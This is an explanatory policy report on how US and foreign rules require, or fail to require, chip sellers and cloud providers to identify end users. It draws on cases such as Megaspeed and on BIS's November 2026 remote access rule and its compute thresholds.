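Like the official in the invented chain, Singapore's police needed records from firms in several countries. In February 2025, the police and Singapore Customs began investigating the suspected false declarations by Megaspeed and other companies. The police wanted to know whether the servers had been sent on from Malaysia. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, explains that the police could not rely on the companies' word and had to check it against records from the places where the servers came from and ended up.

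Singapore's police could not get the American seller's records by themselves. They asked for information on Supermicro, a US server supplier, but the company gave only limited cooperation. Singapore raised the problem with US authorities in July 2025 and has repeated its request several times since September, with limited results.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed any offense over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They issued a warning and barred her from returning. Her role matters because Nvidia's approval depended on who owned and ran Megaspeed. The police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

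The Commerce Department opened the American investigation earlier, in 2024, after identifying suspicious activity, and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers jointly inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The November 2026 statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

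The Times' sources said US officials raised their concerns about Megaspeed with Singapore after the September 2024 inspection, but Singapore's ministry maintains that it first learned of the US interest on June 24, 2025, the day of the joint inspection. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Times also reported that Commerce halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Eight days after Stanciuc's article, the two departments complained of inaccurate reporting but did not identify the reports.

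Nvidia's public statements could also have misled another supplier, such as a data center or lender, because they did not disclose that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. In October 2025, four months after it put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list, Nvidia said its employees had found no evidence of diversion and described Megaspeed as "running a small commercial cloud". It confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not explain why.

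On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips, but does not say that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied any diversion and promised to pursue all legal avenues. Megaspeed has also denied wrongdoing.

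Judging by the public evidence, the ownership check is the weakest link. Nvidia accepted that Megaspeed was not Chinese, although it had only recently separated from a Chinese parent. A human resources manager at Megaspeed's Singapore office told a Times reporter that most of its directors were based in China and most of its clients were Chinese. That would not have settled who owned the company, but it was a good reason to look beyond the filings.

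### Alleged lies about servers in Singapore

In July 2026, Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and Luxuriate Your Life faced fraud charges in Singapore over other server purchases, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). Officers of the first three companies and the alleged controller of the fourth also face charges. The charges in Singapore's server cases include fraud by false representation, which carries a prison term of up to 20 years.

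In this case, the link that allegedly failed was between the server supplier and its customer. Police arrested nine people in February 2025 and accused them of making "misleading claims" about where the servers would end up. A supplier that asks for the destination and receives a false answer has done part of its job, but it still does not know where its servers are. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build servers around Nvidia's chips and sell them directly or through intermediaries, so Nvidia might be two or three contracts away from the buyer.

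Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, not a request from another country, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). The law minister did not connect the case to any Chinese buyer at the time. Nvidia had reportedly already asked Supermicro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought.

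Singapore does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally, so its prosecutors have to show that someone lied, not just that a chip restricted by the US went to a forbidden destination. An intermediary that forwarded servers without making a false statement might break US law without committing fraud that Singapore could charge.

### Chinese users who rented openly

In other cases, Chinese users rented computing power without any reported attempt to mislead the supplier. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, in servers that the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought. This chain was much shorter than the invented one, and an owner that rents directly to a start-up can learn the customer's name and headquarters from the contract.

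Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, used Blackwell chips through Datasection, a company in Japan. Tencent is so well known that any supplier that learned its name would have known it was Chinese. At the time, that alone would not have made an ordinary rental illegal.

These arrangements differ from smuggling because the chips stay where the seller sent them. An inspector could visit the data center in Indonesia or Japan, count every chip and find nothing missing. To identify the Chinese user, the inspector would have to read the rental contract or the operator's account records. For the same reason, Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed could not show who was using the chips, even if they accounted for every chip.

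In August 2024 Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents and found that organizations were getting access to American clouds through other companies. One was Shenzhen University, which used Nvidia chips on Amazon's cloud, though its name may not have been on the account.

The tender documents are good evidence of what the universities and institutes wanted to buy, and sometimes of which intermediary won the contract. They are weaker evidence of use, because a buyer can cancel an order or leave an account idle. An investigator would need the cloud company's billing records to prove how many chips a university used and for how long. Remote access of this kind was generally legal in 2024, so no American agency had an obvious reason to collect those records.

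According to Stanciuc's August report, a senior White House official in July 2026 accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips. The official also accused it of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the statement with the Commerce Department. If Moonshot only rented the chips, it may have broken no rule. The legal question depends on how the Thai party got the chips and for whom, which nobody outside the government can check without the party's name.

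### Funnull and the resale of internet addresses

The same problem arose earlier in cybercrime. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull, a company that bought internet addresses in bulk from cloud companies and resold them to scam sites. An investigator who traced an address to the cloud company would have found an account belonging to Funnull, or to whoever had opened it for Funnull, rather than to the scammers.

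Blocking one address at a time does little against a reseller that has many, so the cloud company has to find out which accounts belong to the reseller and close them together. Its own records may link the accounts through shared payment details or contacts.

The Treasury's action is an official finding against Funnull, but not a criminal conviction. It does not show that the cloud companies knew about the scams when they supplied the addresses. What they should have noticed depends on when they received complaints and whether those complaints could be traced to the same customer.

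A scam site has to be visible to its victims, so outsiders can find it, record its address and complain to the provider. A company can train an AI model without publishing anything, and when it releases the model, users cannot tell from the answers which data center it used. Investigators of AI compute will therefore get fewer complaints from outsiders and will depend more on contracts, account records and leaks.

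### Lies and unasked questions

Two of the seven chains compared below involve a suspected or alleged lie about servers. In four others, there is no public allegation that anyone lied to a supplier about the user. The seventh, Funnull, is harder to classify because the Treasury's case is about what Funnull did with the addresses, not what it told the cloud companies to get them.

| Chain | How it came to light | False statement alleged? | What remains unproved |
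|---|---|---|---|
| Servers bought for Megaspeed | Official investigations, trade records and press reports | Yes, Singapore is investigating suspected false declarations | Whether servers went to China |
| Megaspeed to Apex, computing power | Internal contract approvals seen by Reuters | No | Which deals went ahead and who used the chips |
| Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | Anonymous tip-off | Yes, Singapore has charged them with fraud | The charges themselves and the servers' final destination |
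| Indosat to INF Tech | Press reports | No | What the chips were used for |
| Datasection to Tencent | Press reports | No | What the chips were used for |
| Amazon's cloud to Shenzhen University | Procurement documents | No | How much computing power the university used |
| Cloud companies to Funnull to scam sites | US sanctions | Unclear | What the cloud companies knew when they sold the addresses |

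Both alleged lies were about physical servers, which US law already restricted, so someone sending one to China had a reason to give a false destination. A Chinese company renting the same server in Malaysia or Japan usually had no such reason, because the rental was legal and it could pay the supplier under its real name. In the four rental cases, the missing safeguard was generally a duty to ask who the end user was and, if it was a restricted company, to refuse or seek a license.

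Chinese renters may not keep using their own names. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for many of the larger rentals, which gives some customers a new reason to hide. A supplier that asks who the end user is without checking may start to receive the kind of false answer that Singapore's prosecutors allege in the server cases. Officials should be careful about using the old rentals to estimate how honest customers will be under the new rule.

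Several of the cases also fit more than one description. Megaspeed may have done nothing more than rent computing power to Apex lawfully, or it may also have bought some of the machines on Apex's behalf in breach of US rules and made false declarations about others. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others, and the Entity List rule does not establish which are true.

### Why exposed cases cannot show how common such chains are

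Seven chains are too few to calculate a rate from, and they are not a random sample. Some became known because a Chinese public institution published a tender, others because reporters obtained company documents or someone sent the police a tip. A private company that rents through a private reseller publishes no tender, so if nobody leaks the contract, the chain could run for years without appearing in any list of cases.

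The selection can also distort the share of cases that involve lies. Suppose 80 of 100 chains are open rentals and 20 involve a false statement. If outsiders discover 10 percent of the open rentals and 5 percent of the others, they will find eight open rentals and one chain with a false statement. Lies would make up 11 percent of the known cases but 20 percent of all cases. The error could just as easily go the other way, because police and journalists put more effort into finding fraud than into cataloging legal rentals.

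The exposed cases probably also overrepresent large deals, because trade reporters notice an unknown company that imports $2 billion worth of servers but are unlikely to notice one that rents 40 chips. This makes the cases more useful to an export official who is mainly worried about training runs than to an investigator looking for one criminal on one server. King's lower estimate of Chinese rentals has a related weakness, because it also rests on press reports.

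Demand for overseas chips went beyond the companies in the table. In November 2026, four days before the new rule came out, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared tighter restrictions. The report, *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), which ran in The Business Times, cites three unnamed people who said that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity and that some companies had contacted data center operators. Smaller AI labs were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. The three people did not say how many chips were involved or name the cloud provider, so the report is evidence that more companies wanted such deals, but it does not show how many got them or how many would have gone through an intermediary.

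## Finding which firm the law requires to identify the user

An official tracing the hypothetical chain can ask each firm who its customer is, but a firm that was never required to find out may have no information to give. Before November 2026, US law imposed substantial requirements on companies that shipped AI chips but very few on companies that rented them out. The difference goes back to a 2009 BIS letter.

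### Why renting out a computer was not an export

US export rules mainly apply when someone sends goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the rules also covered cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered that they did not, because a company that provides computing capacity ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it did not become an exporter when a customer sent the results of a computation abroad.

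BIS cautioned that a provider that sent the customer non-public software or manuals could be exporting them. Americans also needed a license for any service, including cloud computing, that they knew would directly help someone build missiles in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Knowing included being aware of a high probability that the service would do so, so a provider could not safely ignore strong signs of a weapons program. But it had no duty to look for them, and the company that wrote to BIS had said it could not see what its customers ran. BIS added that Treasury sanctions might require a separate license to serve some places or people.

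One of the company's questions concerned computers sent abroad under a license exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even over a network. BIS decided that the bar did not apply to a cloud that spreads work over many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a user was on. The neocloud in the invented chain could not have made that argument about its bare-metal rental, because its records show which 100 servers it gave the reseller.

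The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on the provider's server without downloading it. A foreign government agency could use restricted encryption software on an American server without a license, because no copy of the software left the country.

Both opinions addressed particular facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The industry still relied on them. When BIS was considering limits on remote access to AI chips in late 2023, the software trade group BSA (2023) cited both as the agency's historical position. A cloud company with no record of its customers' nationality could point to a letter in which BIS had told a similar company that it did not need such a record.

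### What the 2024 proposal would have collected

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could get the records. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers, including anyone acting as a "lessee or sub-lessee". President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the plan to foreign resellers and to foreigners training large AI models. Both orders relied on emergency powers rather than export law, so they could cover server rentals even though these were not exports.

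In the proposal that followed in January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted each provider to run a written customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect:

- the customer's name and any other names it did business under
- its address, the country where it was incorporated and the places from which it would use the service
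- the names of its beneficial owners
- its means of payment, such as a card, account or cryptocurrency wallet number
- an email address and telephone number
- the network addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access

BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered checking them too burdensome and unnecessary. Of the listed items, only the network addresses would have kept producing new information after the customer signed up. A front company could have provided most of the rest truthfully without revealing the developer.

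The test for a beneficial owner resembled the one that Ana's bank applied to her bakery. It covered anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. The provider would have had to verify the foreign customer and any foreign owners, through documents or other means, until it reasonably believed it knew who they were. It could have chosen its methods according to the risk. Its program would have had to specify when it would refuse, restrict or close the account if verification failed. The provider would also have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

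The provider would have had to run the full verification only on foreign customers. It would still have had to ask every customer for enough information to tell Americans from foreigners, and to use reasonable diligence when someone claimed to be American.

BIS defined the customer as whoever signed the contract with the provider. The beneficial owners were the people who owned or controlled that customer, whether or not they benefited from the computing. If a Singaporean director owns all of the front company and has a service contract with the Chinese developer, the developer owns no shares. It could be recorded as a beneficial owner only if the contract gave it "substantial control", and BIS was still asking the public how to define that term.

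### How far the duty reached through resellers

BIS treated American resellers as providers with the same duties as other providers, although they could adopt their supplier's identification program instead of writing their own. It could not regulate foreign resellers as easily, so it proposed to do so through their American suppliers.

The supplier would have had to make each foreign reseller run an identification program of the same standard. It would also have had to give BIS a list of its foreign resellers, certify their programs every year and provide a copy of any program within ten days of a request. If the supplier received evidence that a reseller was not running its program, it would have had to take steps to close the account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Commerce could also have barred American providers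 from serving a foreign company with a pattern of supplying servers to hackers. That power might have suited a case like Funnull's.

Suppose the neocloud in the invented chain is a Delaware company and the reseller is Singaporean. The neocloud would have had to make sure the reseller verified the front company and its owners. The official could then have expected the reseller to have a proper file on its customer, which it may not have today.

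The proposal was less clear about a second foreign reseller in the chain. BIS's explanation described a foreign reseller as a foreigner with an account at a US provider, but the text of the rule did not say that the account had to be with a US provider. On the narrower reading, a reseller that sold to another foreign reseller would have had to identify that company, but the second reseller would not have had to identify anyone. On the broader reading, every foreign company that resold the service would have had to identify its customers. This could have included the front company that obtains servers for the developer, so the firm hiding the developer would have been the one required to identify it.

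The duty also depended on which company signed the contract. After commenters objected, BIS excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. A Delaware neocloud operating in Malaysia through a branch would have been covered, but a Malaysian subsidiary would not have been, even if the same engineers ran the same machines. The proposal applied only to services that an American owned or that ran on US territory. The neocloud might have argued that this excluded a service running in Malaysia on a Singapore company's chips.

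The maximum civil penalty would have been $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 800 chips for a year costs about $14 million, so the maximum penalty would have been about $28 million. A willful violation could also have led to up to 20 years in prison.

### Reports on large training runs

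BIS also wanted providers to report foreigners who might train an AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Providers would have had 15 days after learning of such a transaction. The report would have named the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, estimated the number of calculations, and given the start and end dates, the type of chip and the precautions against theft of the model's weights. A foreign reseller would have sent its report to its American supplier, which would have had to pass it to BIS.

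In one worked example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on equipment colocated in someone else's building. The company has to report the training, and BIS did not require the landlord to do so. This makes sense, since the landlord mostly sees how much power the equipment uses. But a bare-metal provider does no training itself and may not know that its customer is doing any. It would have had to report only if it knew or had reason to know about the training, and deliberately avoiding the facts would not have exempted it.

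BIS left the size of a reportable model to later rules, but Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and might achieve 40 percent of that during training. At that rate, the 800 chips in the invented chain would need about ten years to reach the threshold, and reaching it in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. The reports might have revealed the largest foreign training runs, but an official interested in a customer with hundreds of chips would have had to rely on the identification program.

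### Objections to the proposal

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition of IaaS could cover almost any online service that lets users enter information. That overstates the main definition, which requires that customers be able to run software of their choosing. But BIS's explanation also included services that speed up websites, relay traffic or translate domain names into network addresses, and many customers of those services run no software of their own on them. The objection is stronger for those services than for rented GPU servers, which clearly fit the definition.

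Other critics doubted that the checks would stop capable attackers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that broke into networks using valid accounts. If a hacker uses someone else's account, checking the account holder identifies the victim. ITIF also worried that the program would take staff and money away from work that does find attacks. The Volt Typhoon example is less persuasive for AI training, because an account holder is likely to notice a bill for hundreds of chips it did not order.

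The Institute for Security and Technology expected foreign attackers to pay Americans to open accounts for them, or to invent American identities and sign up from American network addresses. The lighter check on Americans would have made this attractive, and providers might have trusted these accounts too much. According to The Record, cloud companies had made a similar argument about fake identities and complained about the cost before BIS published its proposal.

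The institute preferred an alternative in the proposal, which would let Commerce exempt a provider from the identification program if the provider ran a good program for detecting abuse. Commerce would also consider whether the provider shared information with other providers. This might work well against hackers, whose attacks produce complaints and unusual traffic. It would help an export official much less, because a Chinese company training a model gives an abuse team nothing to detect. Exempt providers would still have had to report large training runs, but they could have stopped collecting the names and owners of their other customers.

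In comments on an earlier consultation in 2021, some companies asked for assurance that the checks would be compatible with European and Californian data protection law. BIS replied that it had tried to ensure that those laws either did not protect the information or made an exception for it. It also proposed limiting access to the records to employees who needed them. Still, a provider has to question its American customers to find out which customers are foreign, so providers would have collected information about nearly everyone under a rule aimed at foreigners.

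BIS estimated that the program would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. For the low figure, it assumed about 25 affected companies. For the high one, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although it thought most of them did not resell IaaS. BIS could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers knew it, so it assumed that about half of the providers had at least one. It expected each customer check to take 20 minutes on average, including record-keeping. That seems reasonable for a person with a passport and a credit card, but optimistic for a company owned through three others abroad.

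### What became of the proposal

BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal when a legal database collected a copy in March 2025. Providers still had no such duty in spring 2026, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*.

Trump also removed part of the legal basis on January 20, 2025, when he revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which contained the instructions on foreign resellers and training reports. Trump's own 2021 order mentions sub-lessees, so Commerce could probably use it to revive some of the checks on resold servers. Until it does, providers that verify foreign customers this way do so by choice or because another law requires it.

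### Naming remote users of chips sold to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to ask for the names of remote users, but only for chips going to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the near-automatic refusal of licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from the United States to China or Macau. BIS would now review these applications case by case.

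The rule limits a chip's memory speed and its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, under the limit of 21,000. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the figures.

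The exporter applies for the license and has to find out several things about the use of the chips:

- how the Chinese recipient will screen its customers, so that military users and companies on US restriction lists cannot get remote access
- which remote users it expects to have in eight places (Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela), or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there
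- if the recipient rents out computing power, whether it will keep models trained on the chips from prohibited users and keep their weights from anyone not disclosed to BIS

This goes further than the 2024 proposal in one respect, because it lists end users and not just customers. If a Chinese cloud company names a reseller that will pass the chips on, it has not properly answered the question. But the exporter depends on the recipient for the names, and the recipient may not know who its customers' customers are. The list also covers only intended users, so it can soon go out of date. BIS promises to routinely check the exporter's statements by any method it thinks appropriate, though checking a customer list inside China could be difficult without the recipient's help.

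The January rule required exporters to list a Shanghai developer that rented H200s from a cloud company in China, but it did not require anyone to list the developer if it rented the same chips from a data center in Malaysia. A compliance officer who read only this rule might have overestimated how much the US government knew about remote users.

### Finding the parent of an overseas buyer

The duty to look for a Chinese parent is older than the rule on H200s, but for about a year it was unclear whether it still applied to all advanced chips. The duty comes from a license requirement that BIS introduced in November 2023, which also covers parents in other arms-embargoed countries. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, absorbed the part of this requirement that covered the most powerful chips. Four months later, Commerce announced that it would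 not enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided on May 12, 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule under the law that lets Congress review new regulations. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. BIS had promised not to enforce it, but exporters might still have to obey an older requirement it contained.

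On May 31, BIS confirmed that it was still enforcing the older requirement. However, genuine data center operators that already had such chips and otherwise followed the export rules could keep using and servicing them until further notice. An official who finds restricted chips in a Chinese-owned data center abroad should therefore ask when and how they arrived before treating their continued use as a violation.

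This requirement concerns the company that gets the chips, not the people who log in to them. The seller in the invented chain has to find the ultimate parent of the Singapore company. If the owners are Singaporean, the seller has met the parent test, even though a Chinese developer is using 800 of the chips. The wording leaves room for argument, because it covers chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. If Megaspeed did buy racks for Apex, for example, Apex's parent might matter as well as Megaspeed's.

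### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted to settle the question BIS had answered in 2009, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind BIS's export rules, so that BIS could control remote access to chips as well as their shipment.

The House vote did not oblige any cloud company to identify its users. Even if the bill became law, it would mainly give BIS a clearer power, and BIS would still have to decide who must ask whom and how much compute a customer could rent without a license. In November, BIS used its existing powers to restrict how data centers may use the chips. This let it regulate remote access without first declaring that renting out a computer was an export.

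### What the host countries require

Malaysia requires a permit from whoever moves AI chips out of the country. The permit may help an official find out where a server went, but a developer who logs in from abroad doesn't move a server, so the landlord and the neocloud have no reason to apply for a permit for that developer.

Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to let the government regulate major cloud and data center companies. The amendment covers the security of their services and incident reporting, not the identification of users. Singapore's fraud law can punish a company for lying about where servers will go, as alleged in the pending cases there, but it does not require suppliers to ask where they will go.

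The NIS2 Directive, the European Union's main cybersecurity law, requires cloud and data center companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. It also contains a duty to verify customers, but that duty applies to companies that register internet domain names. The EU's 2023 e-evidence regulation lets criminal investigators directly order an online service provider in another member state to hand over subscriber records. This can save months, but the regulation does not create a general duty to collect records in advance, so an investigator may quickly receive a file that contains only a reseller's name.

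US law now also applies more directly to chips in some of these countries. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a US license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report those sales. The Singapore company's purchase would now probably need a license, so BIS could ask about the neocloud and its customers before the chips left. BIS would not have that chance with chips that arrived earlier.

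The table leaves out the November controls. "Customer's customer" means anyone who gets the computing power through another company's account or contract.

| Instrument | Firm with the duty | Person to be identified | Does it reach a customer's customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 | None | Nobody, though knowingly helping with certain weapons work required a license | No |
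| Proposed rule of January 2024, apparently never finalized | US IaaS provider, which had to impose the duty on its foreign resellers | Foreign customer and its beneficial owners | Yes, through the first foreign reseller; unclear after that |
| January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China and Macau | Exporter, using information from the recipient | Recipient, and remote end users in or with a parent in eight listed places | Yes, if the recipient knows and names them |
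| License requirement confirmed in May 2026 | Exporter or other supplier of the chips | Company receiving the chips and its ultimate parent | No, unless the chips are "for" that customer |
| Remote Access Security Act, as passed by the House | None until BIS writes a rule | Left to BIS | Left to BIS |
| Malaysia's re-export permit | Company sending chips out of Malaysia | Recipient of the chips | No |
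| Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, as amended in 2024 | Major cloud and data center companies, for security and incident reports | Nobody | No |
| EU's NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data center companies, for security and incident reports | Nobody, except holders of domain names | No |

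## Testing a chain against the US remote access rule of November 2026

Since November 19, 2026, the neocloud in the invented chain may need a US license because of who uses its chips, even if the chips never leave their racks in Malaysia. BIS created this requirement when it added section 744.24 to the US export rules through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. This is an "interim final rule", so it took effect at once, but BIS may still change it after reading public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

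BIS attached the license requirement to the chips, without withdrawing its 2009 opinion that renting out computing capacity is not an export. Under US export law, changing what an item is used for within one foreign country counts as an "in-country transfer", so a data center can make a transfer without moving anything. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not, on its face, overturn all of it.

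The requirement depends on an export or a transfer abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Ohio. Nobody has exported those chips, and BIS's summary of the rule refers to overseas data centers.

### Covered chips and what counts as knowledge

A compliance officer at the neocloud would first check whether the rule covers the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster, section 744.24 covers the advanced chips in entry 3A090 of the US control list, the computers in entry 4A090 that contain them, and related products in other entries. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which is also in entry 3A090. The section covers the neocloud's H100 servers.

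It makes no difference whether a foreign company built the servers. US export rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value. A supplier cannot use this exemption if it knows the product is meant for a use that section 744.24 restricts.

The officer then has to ask what the company knows, because a supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that a data center will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to a restricted company. Under US export rules, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen, and BIS can infer knowledge if someone deliberately avoided learning the facts.

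Suppose the reseller tells the neocloud that its customer is a Singaporean film studio. If a salesperson at the neocloud has an email in which the reseller mentions "the client's research team in Hangzhou", the neocloud cannot safely rely on the film studio story. If the neocloud asked sensible questions, received plausible answers and saw nothing to contradict them, it could argue that it did not know. A neocloud that asked nothing and received no warning signs is a harder case, because BIS would have to show that it deliberately avoided asking.

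### Indirect access and whose headquarters counts

The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. Three contracts separate the neocloud from the Chinese developer, but the developer still has indirect access, and the front company is renting the chips for the developer. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, by contrast, the customer was whoever signed the contract.

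A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries on that list, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. For this purpose, China includes Hong Kong.

Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, is restricted because of its parent. The Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker is probably restricted too, because its own headquarters are in Shanghai. Employing Chinese engineers does not make a Singaporean company restricted.

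BIS expects companies to check more than a customer's headquarters. In its summary, it requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers and to find out whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls those customers, even partly or through other companies. A Chinese investor's 30 percent stake in a Singaporean company does not change where that company is headquartered, but it gives the officer a reason to find out who runs the company.

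### How many chips reach 12 million

No license is needed under section 744.24 unless the computing power exceeds 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). An H100, like an H200, performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The law firm Perkins Coie equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or a similar 15,800 each, in *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*.

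At a TPP of 15,832 per chip, the 758th chip passes the 12 million threshold. The reseller's 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.67 million, which is 6 percent over. The newer Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough to pass the threshold. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech was reported to be using in Indonesia would come to about 83 million, roughly seven times the threshold.

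Some contracts do not specify chips. Megaspeed's agreement to supply Apex with another 44,820 petaflops, for example, gives a speed but not the bit length of the operations. The TPP is about 179 million if the operations are four-bit and about 717 million if they are 16-bit. Both are far over the threshold, but for a smaller contract the officer would have to ask which bit length the seller meant.

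TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing. A customer that rents 800 H100s for one day therefore exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 750 for a year does not, even though it gets about 340 times as much computing. At 16-bit precision, which is common in training, an H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, the 750 chips could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the year, roughly a tenth of the 10²⁶ at which Biden's 2023 order would have required a report on a training run.

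### Adding up customers and sites

It is unclear from the word "aggregate" whether the officer should add up the TPP of several Chinese customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, giving each a TPP of 6.33 million and a combined TPP of 12.67 million. BIS's background explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" when discussing new chip sales, which suggests counting each customer separately. But it refers to "companies" when discussing existing data centers, which suggests a combined count. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how BIS adds up the chips. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious officer would combine the TPP of all restricted customers.

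In a managed cloud, it may also be unclear how many chips one customer has. A customer might be able to start jobs on any of 5,000 chips, use 300 on average and occasionally use 900. The threshold applies to "access", which could mean any of these numbers. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers from the rest. That separation would also give officials a definite set of machines to count.

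Chips at different sites count together if the data centers are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. If the neocloud kept 400 of the reseller's chips in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand, and its software managed both sites as one pool, the total would be 12.67 million. If the sites ran separately, each would total 6.33 million and neither would pass the threshold.

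| H100s available to restricted companies | Aggregate TPP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 757 at one site | 11.98 million | No |
| 800 at one site | 12.67 million | Yes |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12.67 million | Yes |
| 400 at each of two unlinked sites | 6.33 million per site | Apparently not |
| 400 for each of two customers at one site | 6.33 million each, 12.67 million together | Depends on how BIS adds up customers |

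Bare-metal rental makes the question about linked sites harder to answer because the renter controls the software. The developer could connect the two groups of servers itself and train one model on both. The definition includes digital links, but it is unclear whether a connection made by the customer turns the neocloud's sites into linked data centers. Heavy, regular traffic between the reseller's servers in Malaysia and Thailand would be a reason for the neocloud to ask whether the developer has connected them.

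If the developer rented 400 chips from each of two neoclouds, each company would see only half of the total. An official would need both companies' records to find all 800 chips, and the rule might still not require a license if the sites were unlinked.

### When the use changes after delivery

The server seller may have had no reason to expect a Chinese user when it shipped the chips. If the data center later starts providing computing power above the threshold to restricted companies, BIS still requires the owner, the operator of the data center or another party that makes the transfer to get a license. This applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

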